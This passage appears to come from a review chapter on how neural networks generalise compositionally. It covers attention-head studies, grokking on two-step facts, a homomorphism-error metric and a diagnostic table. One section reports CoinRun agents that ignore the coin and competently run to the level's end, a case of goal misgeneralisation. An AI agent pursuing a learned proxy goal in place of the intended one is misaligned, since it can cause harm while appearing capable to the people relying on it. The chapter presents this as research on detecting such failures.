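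Each example assigns colours to letters, such as red to A, blue to B and pink to D, and shows a function in use. If "B S D" gives pink, blue, pink, then S outputs the colour of its second argument, then the first, then the second again. So "A S B" must give blue, red, blue. The assignments change from example to example, as in Lake and Baroni's meta-learning. The model got 94% of 2,000 new examples right.

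Tang and colleagues switched off the model's *attention heads*, the parts that move information between positions, to find out which ones it needed. The heads they identified carry out a procedure with three steps:

1. For each colour in the sample output, find the place of its letter in the sample command. The first colour is pink, which belongs to D, the third symbol of "B S D".
2. Label each colour with the place of its letter in the question. In "A S B", red gets place 1 and blue gets place 3.
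3. Go through the sample output and write the colour whose label matches. The first place needed is 3, so the answer starts with blue.

The procedure never uses the identity of the function, and simple linear decoders could not recover it from the model's internal states. To test this account, Tang and colleagues swapped the place labels of two letters inside the model. Attention in the main output head moved to the other colour, as predicted, and accuracy fell from 94% to 76%. Other heads do some of the same work, so accuracy did not fall further. Randomly shuffling the labels had no such systematic effect.

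This procedure is close to a general rule, since it works for any letters and for functions that weren't in the model's training data. But when Tang and colleagues moved the function symbol to the front, as in "S A B", accuracy dropped to chance. The procedure depends on the function symbol being second, as it always was in training. So the model can apply a function to new arguments, as the 94% shows, but not however the question is written. A researcher who saw only the low score would wrongly conclude that the model can't do it at all.

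A larger version of the model, with up to five arguments per function, had a similar set of heads. But it is still a small model with an artificial task, and nobody knows whether large language models work the same way.

### Facts stored in the wrong layers

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, explain a failure that looks at first like a missing rule. They trained eight-layer direct models on invented facts of the form "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964", and on two-step facts that combine them, such as "Barack's wife was born in 1964". The 2,000 entities had 20 single facts each. Of these 40,000 facts, 95% could be used in two-step training examples, and the other 5% appeared only on their own.

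The models fitted their training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point they got at most 9% of new two-step facts right. With about 50 times as much training, accuracy on new combinations of the 95% rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called *grokking*. On combinations of the other 5%, accuracy stayed at zero even after 2 million steps.

To find out why, Wang and colleagues replaced individual internal states with states from a run on a different question and checked whether the answer changed. They also converted internal states into the words they most resembled. After grokking, the lower layers look up the first fact and pass on the connecting entity, here Michelle. The upper layers then look up the second fact. Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of any fact they use. Training encourages them to store only facts that have served as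 a second step.

On the held-out facts, the model still found the right connecting entity and passed on the right second relation. However, its upper layers had no copy of the second fact. So the model had learned to chain two facts, but only when the second fact had been used as the second step during training.

The same kind of model succeeded at comparisons. Wang and colleagues gave 1,000 entities values for 20 attributes, such as age, and trained the model to say which of two entities had the higher value. After long training, it also compared entities correctly on facts it had seen only on their own. A comparison needs two facts, but neither depends on the other, so the model looks both up at once in the lower layers, where it stores all its single facts, and compares them in higher layers. Pengmei and colleagues' direct models showed the same contrast between chained lookups and comparisons.

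If the missing copy is the cause, letting the upper layers use the lower layers' weights should help. When Wang and colleagues made the last four layers share the weights of the first four, the model began to combine the held-out facts, though much more slowly than it did the other facts. This is good evidence for their explanation.

They also suggest why the model eventually uses the general method. With 38,000 practised facts and nine two-step examples per fact, memorising everything means storing 380,000 facts. The general method needs only two copies of each single fact, or 76,000. Training includes weight decay, which favours solutions that need less storage. With 18 two-step examples per fact, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished fitting its training data.

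### Long training without the rule

If grokking is when a model acquires a rule, a late rise in accuracy would be evidence of the rule. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* with models that share weights between layers, using facts of the same form. They also trained some models on extra two-step examples, each pairing a held-out fact with a practised one. The table shows whether the middle layers contained the connecting entity when the model solved new combinations, and what happened after the model learned 2,000 further facts.

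| Extra examples use the held-out fact | Steps to high accuracy | Connecting entity in middle layers | Combining further facts with old ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| not at all | about 1 million | yes | only when the new fact comes first |
| as first and as second step | under 0.3 million | yes | only when the new fact comes first |
| as second step only | long after fitting the training data | no | fails |

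The first two kinds of model solve the problem in the same way, so the long training was not necessary. He and colleagues argue that a model builds the two-step path early and that the rest of the training connects more facts to it. Enough examples of each fact in each position connect the facts faster, which agrees with the experiments on coverage.

The third kind had the accuracy curve of grokking but lacked the two-step path. It also could not combine the new facts, which supports this reading. The empty middle layers alone would be weaker evidence, because the method of converting internal states into words can miss an entity that the model stores in some other form.

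Even the models with the two-step path could not use a newly learned fact as the second step, although they found the right connecting entity. This is surprising because their layers share weights. The failure suggests that high accuracy on held-out combinations can overstate what a model has learned, just as a low score can understate it. He and colleagues tried only a few kinds of extra examples, and models without shared weights may behave differently.

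### Homomorphism error

Tracing a model's internal steps takes a lot of work, and a single number would be more convenient. An and Du propose one called *homomorphism error*. If a model handles "twice" in the same way for every verb, one fixed operation should turn its internal state for "jump" into its state for "jump twice", and likewise for "walk". Let Φ(e) be the internal state for an expression e. An and Du fit an operation ⋆ to the states and measure how far its predictions are off on average:

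$$\mathrm{HE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[d\big(\Phi(e_1 \circ e_2),\; \Phi(e_1) \star \Phi(e_2)\big)\Big].$$

Here e₁ ∘ e₂ is the combined expression and d is the squared distance. In algebra, a homomorphism is a mapping that preserves the way elements combine, and its error would be zero.

An and Du put up to 15 meaningless words into the training commands. As the number grew, the error for modifiers such as "twice" rose from about 0.002 to 0.012, and accuracy on longer commands fell from about 47% to 42%. A curve through the averages gives an R² of 0.73, which they describe as strong predictive power. But accuracy varied by only five percentage points, there were only 16 noise levels, and the fit needed a quadratic or cubic curve. The added words could also have raised the error and lowered accuracy independently.

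An and Du therefore also trained models with a penalty on the error. Accuracy improved slightly but consistently over five seeds (p = 0.023). However, this evidence is weakened because the penalty does not measure composition. By their description, the operation receives the states for the verb and the modifier, and its target is the average of the two. An operation that simply averages its inputs would meet that target in any network, whatever the network had learned. The error for commands joined by "then" has the same flaw. The penalty may have helped in some other way, perhaps by keeping the internal states small.

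The diagnostic error for modifiers is more meaningful, because there the operation has to predict the combined state from the verb alone. It may be useful on other tasks, but for now it is weak evidence about whether a model has a rule.

### Competent failure in CoinRun

CoinRun shows how much a single score can leave out about what an agent learned. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced this simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts at the far left and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward.

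Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random places. The coin and the places were familiar, but a coin in the middle of a level was a new combination. The agents still ran and jumped well, but they generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. In training, going right had earned exactly the same reward as getting the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn.

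Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The difference matters for safety because an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that stops working. Under their definition, goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent gets little reward in the new setting and its behaviour is better explained by the pursuit of some goal than by a fixed policy with no goal. The agent's goal is hard to identify because "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" would both fit its behaviour, though further experiments favoured "go right".

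The share of levels in which an agent gets the coin shows little about what it learned, because an agent heading to the far right often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Without the baseline, the standard agent's result could be mistaken for partial success. *CoinRun* suggests that the small difference may only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues allowed for accidental contact by calculating how often an agent would have touched an invisible coin.

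The agents could easily learn the intended goal. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, they missed the coin far less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. So the original agents failed because the coin was always at the end of their training levels.

### Telling the explanations apart

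The table lists common patterns of results, the explanations that each one leaves open, and a further experiment that could decide between them.

| Result | Possible explanations | Further test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model fails when a known component takes a new role | It has no general rule, or its rule covers only components it has seen in that role | Add one or two examples of the component in that role. With a general rule, accuracy on the rest should jump; without one, it should climb slowly |
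| Accuracy collapses just beyond the longest training sequence | It stops too early, its position encoding fails, or the longer inputs contain new phrases | Force the correct length, and score inputs with and without new phrases separately |
| Accuracy falls steadily as the number of steps grows | It makes a small error at every step, or its rule works only for short chains | Supply correct intermediate results and score only the next step |
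| Runs with equal in-distribution accuracy differ widely on held-out combinations | The training settings are poor, or the data fit several rules | Train longer with many seeds, then add examples that exclude the other rules |
| The intermediate result is right and the answer is wrong | It can't use that fact or function as a second step, or it ignores the second instruction | Train the same fact or function as the second step of other combinations |
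| The answer is right and the steps are wrong | It knows an equivalent function, or it has memorised the answer | Use inputs on which the shortcut and the rule give different answers |
| Behaviour is competent and the outcome is wrong | It learned another goal that earned the same reward, or it can't recognise the target in a new place | Count each kind of failure separately, and separate the two goals in a few training examples |
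| Accuracy on held-out combinations is high | It has the rule, or it relies on equivalent functions, statistical features or close training examples | Teach it new components on their own, then test them in every position |
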